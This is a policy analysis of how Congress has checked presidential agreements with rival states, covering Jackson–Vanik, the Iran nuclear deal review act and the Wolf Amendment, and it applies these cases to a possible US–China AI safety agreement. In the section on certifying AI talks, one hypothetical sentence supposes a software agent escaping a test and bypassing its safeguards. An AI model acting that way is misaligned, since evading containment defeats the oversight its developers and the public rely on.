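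Bill Clinton had criticized Bush's policy during the 1992 campaign. In May 1993 he renewed China's status for a year and issued an executive order setting conditions for the next renewal. China would have to comply with an agreement on prison labour and make "overall, significant progress" on matters including political prisoners and Tibet. Because of the order, the sponsors of tougher legislation in Congress held off.

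A month before the deadline, China let Wang Juntao, one of the best-known prisoners from the 1989 protests, leave for medical treatment in the United States. His release fell far short of Clinton's conditions. In May 1994 Clinton acknowledged that China had not made significant progress in all the areas he had named. He renewed its trade status anyway and stopped tying it to human rights, keeping only limited penalties such as a ban on importing Chinese guns and ammunition. Revoking the status would have raised tariffs on a large share of Chinese imports and invited retaliation against American exporters, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that he would carry out his threat.

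In 2000 Congress agreed to give China permanent normal trade relations as part of its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The House passed the bill by 237 to 197 and the Senate by 83 to 15. The law also created a commission of legislators and officials to monitor human rights in China. Members could still hold hearings and publish findings, but after the change took effect in January 2002 they no longer had a yearly vote on tariffs.

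### Russia, Magnitsky and forced labour

Clinton certified in 1994 that Russia fully complied with the emigration test, but the amendment applied to Russia for another eighteen years because only Congress could remove a country permanently. Delay became expensive for Americans when Russia joined the WTO in 2012. WTO members must give one another ordinary tariffs unconditionally. A member that opts out of this duty towards a newcomer loses the newcomer's trade concessions (Congressional Research Service, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations*, 2023).

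Many members of Congress were unwilling to reward Vladimir Putin with nothing in return, so Congress combined the repeal with the Magnitsky Act. The Act was named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of a huge fraud. It required the president to bar from the United States, and freeze the American assets of, people responsible for his mistreatment or for other grave abuses in Russia. The House passed the combined bill by 365 votes to 43, and Barack Obama signed it in December 2012. Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children. Sanctions on individuals let Congress punish abuses without raising tariffs on a whole country, though they did not make relations friendly. Congress suspended Russia's normal trade status in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

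In December 2023, the amendment still applied to Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, although successive administrations had certified them as compliant since 1997. Some human rights groups wanted to keep it as leverage. Critics called it outdated because much of the Jewish population of these countries had already left, and one senator described it as a "bilateral irritant". The Congressional Research Service noted that repeal might do little for trade in the short term because all three countries already received ordinary tariffs, and that this could be an argument for keeping the law.

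The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 ties trade to human rights more directly. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, is the product of forced labour, and it bars such goods from the United States. The same rule applies to goods from companies on an official list, wherever in China they operate. To get an exception, an importer must provide "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was involved, and the government must report any exception to Congress. Section 402 lets the president decide each year whether a country qualifies, whereas the 2021 ban applies by default to particular goods, so a president has much less room to give it up in negotiations.

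### Would linkage suit a safety agreement?

The case for linkage is partly democratic. The amendment made Kissinger bargain with a senator over something he would have preferred to settle privately with Dobrynin, and the China waiver required presidents to defend their policy every summer. Members of Congress who distrust a rival may also be more willing to support an agreement that includes something for the people that rival mistreats. Senators made human-rights appeals around the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and the Wolf Amendment already requires a human-rights certification, among other conditions, for NASA's contacts with China.

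The United States lost little by refusing to expand trade with the Soviet Union, because that trade was small. But if Washington shut down an AI accident hotline because Beijing had jailed a dissident, Americans would lose the warnings too. Clinton abandoned a threat that would have hurt American companies, and a threat to give up protection against a shared danger would be even less believable. It would probably do little for the dissident, but an angry Congress or a new president might still carry it out.

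The objection is weaker if the agreement also contains something that Beijing wants and Washington could safely withhold. If it covered both accident warnings and sales of advanced chips, for example, Congress could let the warnings continue unconditionally and make the chip sales subject to a yearly waiver. It could address human rights separately by sanctioning the officials responsible for abuses, as it did in the Magnitsky Act. If members also want to review the warning system each year, they should judge it by whether China has given the warnings it promised. The review should have an end date, because Russia met the Jackson–Vanik conditions and then waited eighteen years for Congress to lift them.

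## The Iran nuclear deal of 2015

In July 2015 Barack Obama's administration promised to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union also joined the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verified these steps in January 2016 and the sanctions relief began, according to Tess Bridgeman's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (Just Security, 2026). Bridgeman had been a legal adviser on Obama's National Security Council. In May 2018 Donald Trump pulled the United States out of the deal.

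### A promise that needed no vote

Obama could have submitted the deal as a treaty, but he had no prospect of finding 67 senators to support it. John Kerry, his Secretary of State, told a House committee in July 2015 that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". A congressional–executive agreement would have needed majorities in both houses, which Republicans controlled. The administration made a non-binding political commitment instead.

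The Obama administration also argued that the deal's legal form mattered little. In November 2015 the State Department wrote to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, that success would depend on verification and on America's ability to reimpose sanctions, whether or not the deal was binding or signed. National Review's *A Trip Down Memory Lane* reprinted the main passages. This was a reasonable answer to the fear that Iran would cheat, but it gave Iran no protection if the United States abandoned the deal.

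Obama could keep his side of the deal because Congress had written waivers into the sanctions laws. *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes one that lets the president suspend penalties for 120 days at a time on foreign banks that handle Iranian oil money, after sending Congress a report and a certification. Most of the relief concerned secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran, while the rules against Americans trading with Iran stayed largely in place. Only Congress could repeal the sanctions laws, and under the deal the administration did not have to ask it to do so until 2023, so the executive branch had to keep renewing the waivers until then.

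Six days after the negotiators finished, the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. UN members must obey the Council's decisions, so the resolution gave legal force to part of the arrangement. It set terms for ending earlier UN sanctions and for restoring them through a "snapback". If a country in the deal reported serious Iranian violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. But the resolution only "calls upon" governments to support the deal. Many lawyers read that phrase as a recommendation, so the resolution did not clearly oblige the United States to stay in the deal.

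The UN Security Council voted to endorse the deal the day after Congress received the text, which annoyed members of both parties. The deal's schedule partly addressed their complaint, because its main commitments did not take effect until at least 90 days after the vote.

### The letter from 47 senators

In March 2015, during the talks, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" a deal that Congress had not approved. Seven Republican senators did not sign, including Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and was seeking Democratic votes for a bill that would let Congress review the deal.

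Obama accused the signatories of making common cause with Iranian hardliners. Other critics said they had broken the Logan Act, a 1799 law against unauthorized diplomacy with governments in dispute with the United States. Prosecution was unlikely because no court has convicted anyone under it and senators have a constitutional role in making agreements. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, told the signatories that revoking a deal would violate international law.

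Cotton and his fellow senator Marco Rubio were largely right about the deal's legal status. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove disagreed with them, but Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) took the State Department's letter to Pompeo as settling the dispute in the senators' favour.

Legislators may properly tell a foreign government what they would vote for, as Henry Jackson in effect did when he demanded equal missile ceilings, and a negotiator can use such demands to get better terms. But in their letter, Cotton and the other signatories named no terms they would accept. They told Iran that American promises might not last, which gave Iran a reason to offer less in return.

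### How a minority protected the deal

Corker's bill passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, with only Cotton against, and became the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. Corker said that it took "power back from the president", as Jonas and Davidson (2022) recall in a law review article on the Act's failures. It applies to any agreement with Iran that relates to Iran's nuclear programme and commits the United States to act, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". The procedure works as follows:

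- Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president sends Congress the text, a certification that it serves American security, and a report on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance.
- Congress has 30 days to review it. The period was 60 days for a deal submitted in the summer of 2015, when the August recess would have interrupted the work.
- During the review, the president may not relieve any sanctions that Congress imposed by statute.
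- If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the president may not relieve those sanctions under the agreement at all. If it enacts a resolution of approval, or does nothing, the relief can go ahead.

The Act explicitly allows an agreement to start without a vote. Disapproval by Congress would have stopped the United States from delivering most of what it had promised, but it would not have cancelled the deal.

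A resolution of disapproval takes effect only if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The 1983 Supreme Court ruling that undid Congress's original veto over Jackson–Vanik waivers also kept Congress from reserving the decision on the Iran deal for itself. The White House was still relying on that ruling in July 2026, when the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) cited it against a resolution directing the president to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran.

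On 10 September 2015, the Senate vote to end debate on a resolution disapproving the deal was 58 to 42, two short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, who later led the party in the Senate, voted with the Republicans (Everett, 2026, *A Trump deal with Iran would likely get a vote in Congress*). The next day the House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162. The review period ended a week later, and Obama never had to use his veto.

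The table shows how much depended on the procedure. It assumes that all 100 senators vote.

| Procedure | Senators needed to save the deal | With 42 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a treaty | 67 | Fails |
| Approval by statute | 60 to end a filibuster, then 51 | Fails |
| Filibuster against disapproval | 41 | Survives |
| Upholding a veto of disapproval | 34 | Survives |

Thirty-four senators could have blocked the deal if it had been a treaty, but under the Act the same number could save it. Senators knew this when they passed the Act, and many of them preferred a vote they could lose to no vote at all. They had just rejected, 57 to 39, an amendment that would have treated the deal as a treaty.

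### Withdrawal and after

The Act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, certified it twice. In October 2017 he refused, saying the relief was disproportionate, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was observing the deal's limits.

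Trump's refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions through a bill that senators could not filibuster. Republicans controlled both houses, but their leaders let the period run out without introducing one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran Deal Saga Continues* notes that the leaders were busy with a tax bill. In May 2018, Trump left the deal on his own authority, and he had restored the sanctions by November.

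Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw, and Biden could not give one. The Republican Study Committee (2022), a group of conservative House members, called any new deal illegitimate unless the Senate ratified it as a treaty, and said it "must be reversed".

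Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That August, Britain, France and Germany began the snapback process, which restored UN sanctions, as Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* recounts. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A memorandum announced that June was meant to end the war and start new nuclear talks, but fighting soon resumed, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

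In November the IAEA was still asking for access to Iran's enriched uranium, while Trump said the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Nine days after that statement, he told Fox News he wanted a permanent deal that would hold even under "an incompetent president" (JNS, *Trump seeks ‘permanent deal’ with Tehran*, 2026). He has since said again that he is not seeking an agreement (Fakti.bg, *Trump: We are not seeking an agreement with Iran*).

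### Would a treaty have survived?

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019), a legal paper on the deal's collapse, partly blames Obama's decision to make a political commitment instead of a treaty. That decision certainly made leaving easier, because Trump could stop renewing the sanctions waivers without giving formal notice or breaking any clear legal duty. A treaty would probably have required notice and made withdrawal look more serious.

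This probably would not have stopped Trump. Nine months after he left the Iran deal, he gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously. Congress has also given presidents broad emergency powers to impose sanctions, so Trump could have brought back many of the sanctions on Iran even if Congress had repealed the old laws.

But this reasoning depends on a treaty that the Senate would never have approved. To reach 67 votes in 2015, Obama would have needed all 46 senators on the Democratic side and 21 Republicans. A deal with that much Republican support would have had far fewer opponents in the party, and Trump might not have campaigned against it. Republican support could have saved the deal, and a treaty would have helped mainly because it required that support. Obama avoided the Senate because Republicans opposed the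 deal, and they then cited the lack of a Senate vote as a reason to end it.

In late 2017, Republican leaders in Congress had a procedure for ending the deal by simple majority but did not use it. Iran had already given up its uranium by then, so restoring sanctions risked a crisis that Republicans would be partly blamed for. Some opponents in 2015 may have found it easier to speak against the deal because it was going to survive anyway.

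### A review act for AI agreements

The review act has no end date, so it still covered agreements with Iran in 2026. The June memorandum committed Iran to leave its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States to issue waivers for Iranian oil immediately. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith concluded, in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, that Trump had to submit the memorandum to Congress and could not waive statutory sanctions for at least 30 days. Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026) reported that Republican leaders and the administration were moving toward the view that the memorandum was only an agreement to hold further talks. Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) criticised the administration for having neither supplied the certification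 nor delayed the sanctions relief by 1 July.

If a president decides that the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act does not apply, Congress can do little about it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can then waive sanctions without waiting, and Congress loses both the compliance reports and the fast procedure for restoring sanctions. An AI review act would be even easier to evade, because "artificial intelligence" is a vaguer subject than one country's nuclear programme. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the senior member of either party on a foreign affairs committee trigger a review. The 2022 reporting law already lets these members request non-binding texts.

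Congress would also need something to withhold. Iran wanted relief from sanctions that Congress had imposed, so Congress could give its review force by freezing that relief. An accident hotline with China might require no change to American law, in which case a similar freeze would not affect it. A deal that also relaxed controls on advanced chips would offer something to freeze, but the executive sets most of those controls by regulation. Congress would first have to pass a law against relaxing them under an agreement it had not reviewed.

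Just Security calls for repealing the Act, objecting that it would have delayed the oil waivers for about 35 days during a fragile ceasefire. To avoid such delays, an AI act could let accident warnings start at once and hold back only the American concessions.

The hardest choice is what happens if Congress does nothing. If concessions go ahead unless Congress blocks them, 34 senators are enough to protect an agreement, and Beijing learns little about whether the next president will keep it. Congress could instead require a vote of approval, with a deadline and no filibuster. The Iran deal would not have passed such a vote, and a useful agreement with China might not either, but any agreement that did pass would have majority support in both houses.

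Periodic certification would still make sense for an AI agreement if Congress limited it to facts, such as whether China had reported accidents as promised. If presidents also had to certify that the agreement was "appropriate and proportionate," any president who disliked it would have a reason to refuse while China was still complying.

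## The Wolf Amendment on NASA's contacts with China

The Wolf Amendment denies money for contacts that might lead to an agreement, so it takes effect earlier than the Iran review act, which let Congress object to a deal the president had already negotiated. Since April 2011 it has restricted direct cooperation with China by NASA and by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who wrote it, chaired the House subcommittee that writes both agencies' budgets. OSTP also works on AI policy, so the amendment could apply directly to AI talks with Beijing.

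### What the text forbids

The amendment is a spending rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a law funding the government. Congress has renewed it every year, with some changes. The version for fiscal year 2026 is section 526 of a bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), and it has four parts.

Part (a) forbids NASA and OSTP to use the money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral policy, programme, order or contract for working with China or a Chinese-owned company. Because the ban covers developing and planning, officials can break it long before anyone signs an agreement. Congress can exempt an activity by passing a later law that specifically authorizes it.

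Part (b) forbids spending on hosting "official Chinese visitors" at facilities that NASA owns or uses. The word "bilateral" does not appear here, so NASA might have to turn away a Chinese official even from an international meeting at one of its centres.

Part (c) allows an exception if NASA or OSTP certifies that an activity will "pose no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security. The agency must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must consult the FBI first, but the text does not give the FBI a veto. The human rights test is much narrower than the one in Jackson–Vanik, because it depends on who attends a meeting rather than on how China treats its citizens.

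Under part (d), the agency must send the certification to the FBI and the House and Senate appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity. The certification must describe the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. The agency does not need the committees' approval, but they write its next budget, so few officials would ignore their objections.

The 2026 text names only NASA and OSTP, so the State Department, which conducts most American diplomacy, is free to deal with China. Some earlier versions also covered the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy. A separate section of the 2026 bill requires NASA, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation to report every quarter on their employees' official travel to China.

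### Why presidents sign it

A president could use the veto to save a Jackson–Vanik waiver or the Iran deal, but it is little help against a rider, because the president has to accept or reject the whole funding bill. The 2026 rider was part of a package that funded NASA, the Commerce and Justice departments and much else. *NASA is funded. Now what?* (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026) reports that the package passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Donald Trump signed it on 23 January, a week before temporary funding ran out. Vetoing it over the paragraph on China would have risked a second government shutdown in four months.

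Yearly renewal favours the ban's supporters in practice, even though the ban expires with each year's funding. Supporters can copy last year's text, while opponents have to persuade the appropriators to remove it. Temporary funding laws also normally carry the old conditions forward.

A rider is weak evidence of what legislators want. The 397 members who voted for the 2026 package were voting for a set of budgets, and some may not have known that the China ban was in it. The rider is as binding as any other act of Congress, but most members have never had to vote on it separately.

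Part (a) applies only to bilateral contacts. After the ban began, NASA staff continued to attend multilateral bodies such as the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where Chinese organizations also take part. Exempting multilateral contacts is sensible because a joint engineering project exposes far more technology than a large committee does, and a ban on all contact would have forced NASA out of any organization that China joined.

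### The dispute of 2011

The first version became law on 15 April 2011 and had no certification procedure. Three weeks later, OSTP's director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in Washington. At a dialogue on innovation policy, he and China's science minister discussed Chinese procurement and intellectual property rules that hurt American companies. He also spoke at the two governments' wider Strategic and Economic Dialogue and hosted a dinner for the Chinese guests. OSTP spent about $3,500 on these activities, including nine employees' time, according to *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong, 2011). On 11 May, the day after the meetings ended, Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether OSTP had broken the law.

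The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with OSTP in September. Its opinion, *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011), starts from the president's exclusive power over diplomacy, which includes deciding when to negotiate, about what, and through whom. Congress therefore could not directly forbid the president to send Holdren to meet the Chinese. The Office concluded that Congress could not do so indirectly either, by barring OSTP from spending any of its budget on diplomacy with China. It also applied this reasoning to supporting work, including briefings, travel, translation, meals and small gifts.

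The Office rejected only part of the rider. It accepted that Congress could block non-diplomatic work and restrict how the government carried out agreements it had already negotiated. For example, Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's part in a conference where American businesses planned how to meet energy-efficiency targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China.

In October, GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) found that the meetings had violated the rider. OSTP did not deny that the rider's wording covered them. GAO declined to consider whether the rider was constitutional, because it leaves that question to the courts and presumes that enacted laws are valid. It also found that spending $3,500 on the meetings breached the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided. Congress had provided nothing for bilateral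 meetings with China.

GAO knew of no court that had considered the rider. The Antideficiency Act makes a knowing and wilful violation a crime, but only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it was very unlikely to charge an official who had followed its own advice. At a November hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China* (2011), Armstrong, a GAO lawyer, said he understood that the department had never prosecuted anyone for such a violation. Holdren told the same hearing that the Justice Department's opinion was binding on him even if GAO disagreed.

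Congress punished OSTP through its budget instead. House appropriators proposed cutting it to $3 million, less than half the office's request, as SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings* reported. The final law cut it by more than $2 million, to $4.5 million, according to Chemistry World's *Office of Science and Technology Policy has its funding cut*. The cut was about 600 times what the office had spent on the meetings. The Justice Department's argument did not protect the office from this cut because it concerned only money Congress had already provided.

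The same law exempted contacts that carried no risk of technology transfer, in areas such as disaster response, as long as NASA notified Congress first.

### If the science office led AI talks

The dispute could easily return if OSTP led AI talks with Beijing. The table shows how the amendment's current text and the Justice Department's 2011 reasoning would apply to some hypothetical cases.

| Activity | The rider's text | The 2011 opinion |
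|---|---|---|
| OSTP's director negotiates an accident-warning agreement with Beijing | Barred unless certified | Allowed as diplomacy |
| OSTP staff help American diplomats prepare for those talks | Barred unless certified | Allowed as support for diplomacy |
| OSTP and a Chinese institute test AI models together | Barred unless certified | Congress can probably bar it |
| OSTP attends a UN meeting on AI with China present | Allowed | Allowed |
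| The State Department negotiates the agreement alone | Allowed | Allowed |

OSTP would struggle to certify serious AI talks honestly. To explain how a software agent escaped from a test, American officials might have to describe what the system could do and which safeguards it had bypassed, and that information has security implications. Under the "no risk" standard, officials cannot weigh a small leak against a large danger to both countries.

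The 30-day notice also makes certification useless for an accident that is still under way. OSTP could try to certify a hotline in advance, but it would have to give the timing and agenda of calls that nobody can predict.

The administration could avoid most of this by having the State Department run the talks. Even then, the text would seem to bar OSTP's experts from helping to plan a bilateral agreement. The White House could rely on the 2011 opinion and let them help anyway, but it would risk another budget cut.

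### A conference and some Moon samples

NASA has sometimes applied the amendment more strictly than Wolf intended. In 2013 its Ames Research Center in California was due to host a conference on planets outside the solar system. The organizers rejected applicants, including some who worked at American universities, because they were Chinese nationals, and several prominent astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf then wrote to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that the amendment did not cover individual Chinese scientists unless they were representing their government or a Chinese company. NASA reversed the decision before the conference.

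Wolf was right about what his amendment said, but the mistake is understandable. NASA had tightened its rules for foreign visitors that year after a spying scare, and an official risks more by wrongly admitting someone, which may lead to a congressional investigation, than by wrongly excluding someone, which usually leads only to a complaint. A similar rule on AI could discourage contacts that Congress never meant to ban.

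The certification procedure can work, if slowly, as it did for China's lunar samples. China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar material in December 2020. China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples in 2023, and late that year NASA told researchers that it had certified the activity to Congress, so NASA-funded scientists could apply. In April 2025 China named Brown University and Stony Brook University among the institutions that would receive samples.

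NASA's certification covered only the Chang'e-5 samples. When Chang'e-6 returned the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, Chinese officials blamed the Wolf Amendment for the lack of cooperation with the United States. They had an obvious interest in blaming the law, but in this case it did put American scientists at a disadvantage, because China had the samples they wanted to study.

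### Did the ban protect American technology?

Wolf justified the ban at the 2011 hearing by saying that China's military ran its space programme and that Chinese spies were targeting American agencies and companies. He also objected to working with a government that imprisoned dissidents and persecuted religious believers. And he complained that Congress had heard little about what the administration was doing, although Holdren had spent 21 days in China on three trips in one year. That last complaint was about democratic consent, and the current notice rule partly addresses it.

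The best evidence of harm presented at the hearing came from the 1990s. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that American companies had helped China make its rockets far more reliable and learn to launch several payloads on one rocket, a skill with military uses. Holdren accepted that China had obtained technology it should not have had, but asked whether NASA had been responsible. Rohrabacher agreed that the distinction was fair, but argued that contacts between companies usually follow cooperation with NASA. Bolden said he knew of no documented case of a NASA agreement transferring technology that gave another country an advantage. As NASA's head he was not a neutral witness, but nobody at the hearing named such a case. Export controls deal with leaks from companies more directly than a ban on NASA's meetings does.

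Bolden also pointed out that NASA had worked with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and that cooperation with Moscow eventually led to the International Space Station. Rohrabacher replied that Soviet rockets had already been as good as American ones, while Chinese rockets had not. By the same reasoning, Chinese AI developers have less to learn from a joint project if they are close behind American ones.

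More recent critics want stricter enforcement. The Washington Examiner editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) claims that China has exploited NASA's research for far too long. In February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar asked about a 2024 paper whose listed authors were all from Stanford or China. The paper acknowledged NASA funding and the use of a Chinese university's supercomputer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*. It may reveal a breach of the amendment, but the reported facts do not show that China gained sensitive technology from the research.

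Grassley and Moolenaar also asked the FBI how many exceptions agencies had requested since 2015. Although each chaired a congressional committee, they apparently did not know. The notices go only to the appropriations committees, so the public and most members of Congress cannot easily tell how often NASA uses the procedure.

### Did it push China to go it alone?

The dates do not fit well with the common claim, repeated in Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026), that China built its own space station because the amendment had excluded it from the international one. China launched its first test module in September 2011, five months after the ban began, and must have started building it years earlier. At the hearing that November, Rohrabacher was already describing China as intent on building a space station and a Moon base. NASA and China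 also had little cooperation to lose. Bolden testified that NASA had signed only one agreement with a Chinese body in the previous decade.

The ban may still have made China more determined by removing any prospect of joining the existing station, but testing that would require knowing what Chinese leaders would have done without it. It did not stop China's progress. WTOP News' *Una nueva carrera espacial se desarrolla en el polo sur* (2026) reported that China had a modern orbiting laboratory and was planning a permanent settlement on the Moon by 2040. China was also preparing a robotic mission to drill for ice near the lunar south pole, which the United States did not expect to attempt until 2027 at the earliest. Supporters of the ban can answer that they only wanted to keep the United States from helping China.

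There is better evidence that the ban damaged a safety channel. In 2011 NASA immediately suspended its agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under which they exchanged data for research on predicting and responding to natural disasters. NASA could no longer receive measurements directly from stations in China, and it cancelled all reciprocal visits. Bolden suggested orbital debris as a subject for new talks, because a collision in orbit can scatter fragments that threaten every country's satellites.

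Some communication continued under the amendment. In early 2021, NASA and China's space agency exchanged position data for their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. In October 2025, a NASA official said that China's agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA to propose moving a Chinese satellite out of the way of an American one. NASA had sent China such warnings for years, so the amendment had not prevented this basic contact. It may have slowed the development of more regular exchanges, but Chinese secrecy could also have done so.

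### Attempts to extend the model

Two 2026 NASA authorization bills in the U.S. Congress could make the ban harder to remove. Authorization bills set an agency's policy, and a ban in one of them could remain in force without yearly renewal. The House version would restrict federal funds for certain space and scientific activities connected with China. The Senate version would bar NASA from cooperating with China and keep Chinese officials out of its centres, according to Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years*. The Senate bill had passed in committee by March but still needed votes in both houses, as Tribou explained in *Congress' updated NASA directive seeks to extend space station life to 2032*.

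The widest extension of the amendment is a rule proposed by the White House budget office. It would in effect apply the amendment's restrictions to every federal agency and every scientist with federal funding, including much academic research on AI. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the rule was due to take effect in December. Unlike Wolf's amendment, which used Congress's power over money to restrain the executive, the rule would let the executive restrain scientists without a new vote in Congress.

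Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025. The bill would ban Americans from doing AI research with many Chinese institutions. It shares the Wolf Amendment's purpose but would punish private people and companies instead of withholding money from government offices.

An AI equivalent of the amendment would bar the State Department and other agencies from spending money on bilateral AI work with China. If it covered negotiations, the executive would have a stronger constitutional objection than it had in 2011, because Congress would be blocking the president's regular diplomats. Limits on joint research and on the transfer of AI models or their code would be easier to defend, since even the Justice Department accepts that Congress can restrict work that is not diplomatic. Like an AI review act, an AI amendment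 would need an exemption for accident warnings.

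## Research-security rules and export controls on work with China

The Wolf Amendment applies to two agencies, but most American rules on scientific work with China apply to universities, companies and individual researchers. Congress and the executive wrote these rules to prevent theft and to keep American technology away from the Chinese military. The rules would also determine how much of an AI safety agreement anyone could carry out, because a promise between two presidents would not itself grant laboratories the export licences they need.

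### The science agreement and its narrower renewal

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. Because it was not a treaty, the Senate did not vote on it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as an umbrella agreement, which sets general terms without requiring any particular project. Agencies have added about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements in fields such as health, agriculture and nuclear safety. The White House science office, which the Wolf Amendment restricts, is responsible for the agreement for the United States.

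Supporters credit U.S.-China scientific cooperation with preventing millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Critics point to more than 400 Chinese patents that American officials linked to the agreement's projects in 2017, which China had commercialized without any commercial benefit to the United States. That figure may reflect poor contract terms as much as theft, since joint projects are supposed to produce inventions. A 2018 revision changed the agreement's terms on intellectual property.

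The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. While negotiating new terms, Joe Biden's administration instead extended it for six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024 (South China Morning Post, 2024). The agreement lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024, about five weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the two governments renewed it for five years. Some Republicans protested that Biden should have left the decision to Trump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

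The new text covers only work between the two governments, whereas the old one also encouraged cooperation between universities. It says neither side should arbitrarily detain or harass visiting researchers, and it adds terms on sharing data. The State Department said the agreement covers basic research and "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". The White House's 2024 list of those technologies includes artificial intelligence and techniques for assessing AI systems. The agreement gives little support to a project that tests models for dangers, although an official could argue that testing a model is different from developing one.

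China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, calls the renewal "a narrow and weak bridge" but says it is better than no framework. It also notes that cooperation remains subject to each country's laws and regulations. The agreement therefore exempts nobody from export controls. *Shifting tech landscape* (May 2026), from the Chinese state outlet ECNS, still listed public health, environmental science and disaster prevention among the subjects of official exchanges.

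### Congress asks for notice

Before the renewal, members of Congress tried to ensure they would see the text in advance. The *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (Congressional Record, 2024), a House bill, would have required 15 days' notice before any science agreement with China took effect. The Secretary of State would have had to send two committees the full text, a justification and a risk assessment. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 50–0, and speakers from both parties supported it on the floor.

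The bill would have required fifteen days' notice to Congress but given it no power of approval. Members could have objected publicly in that time, but they would have needed another law to stop an agreement. The bill covered any "memorandum of understanding, or other contract or agreement" between governments for joint research or sharing technical knowledge, which would include most official plans for joint AI testing. The House passed it in September 2024, the last action recorded in the American Institute of Physics' *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2023* (2023). The administration renewed the science and technology agreement with China three months later. The general law on reporting international agreements entitled Congress to the text only after signature.

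Congress gave up some oversight of the agreement in 2016, when it repealed a 2002 requirement for a report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military. In September 2025, senators proposed a security review of the agreement (Congressional Record, 2025).

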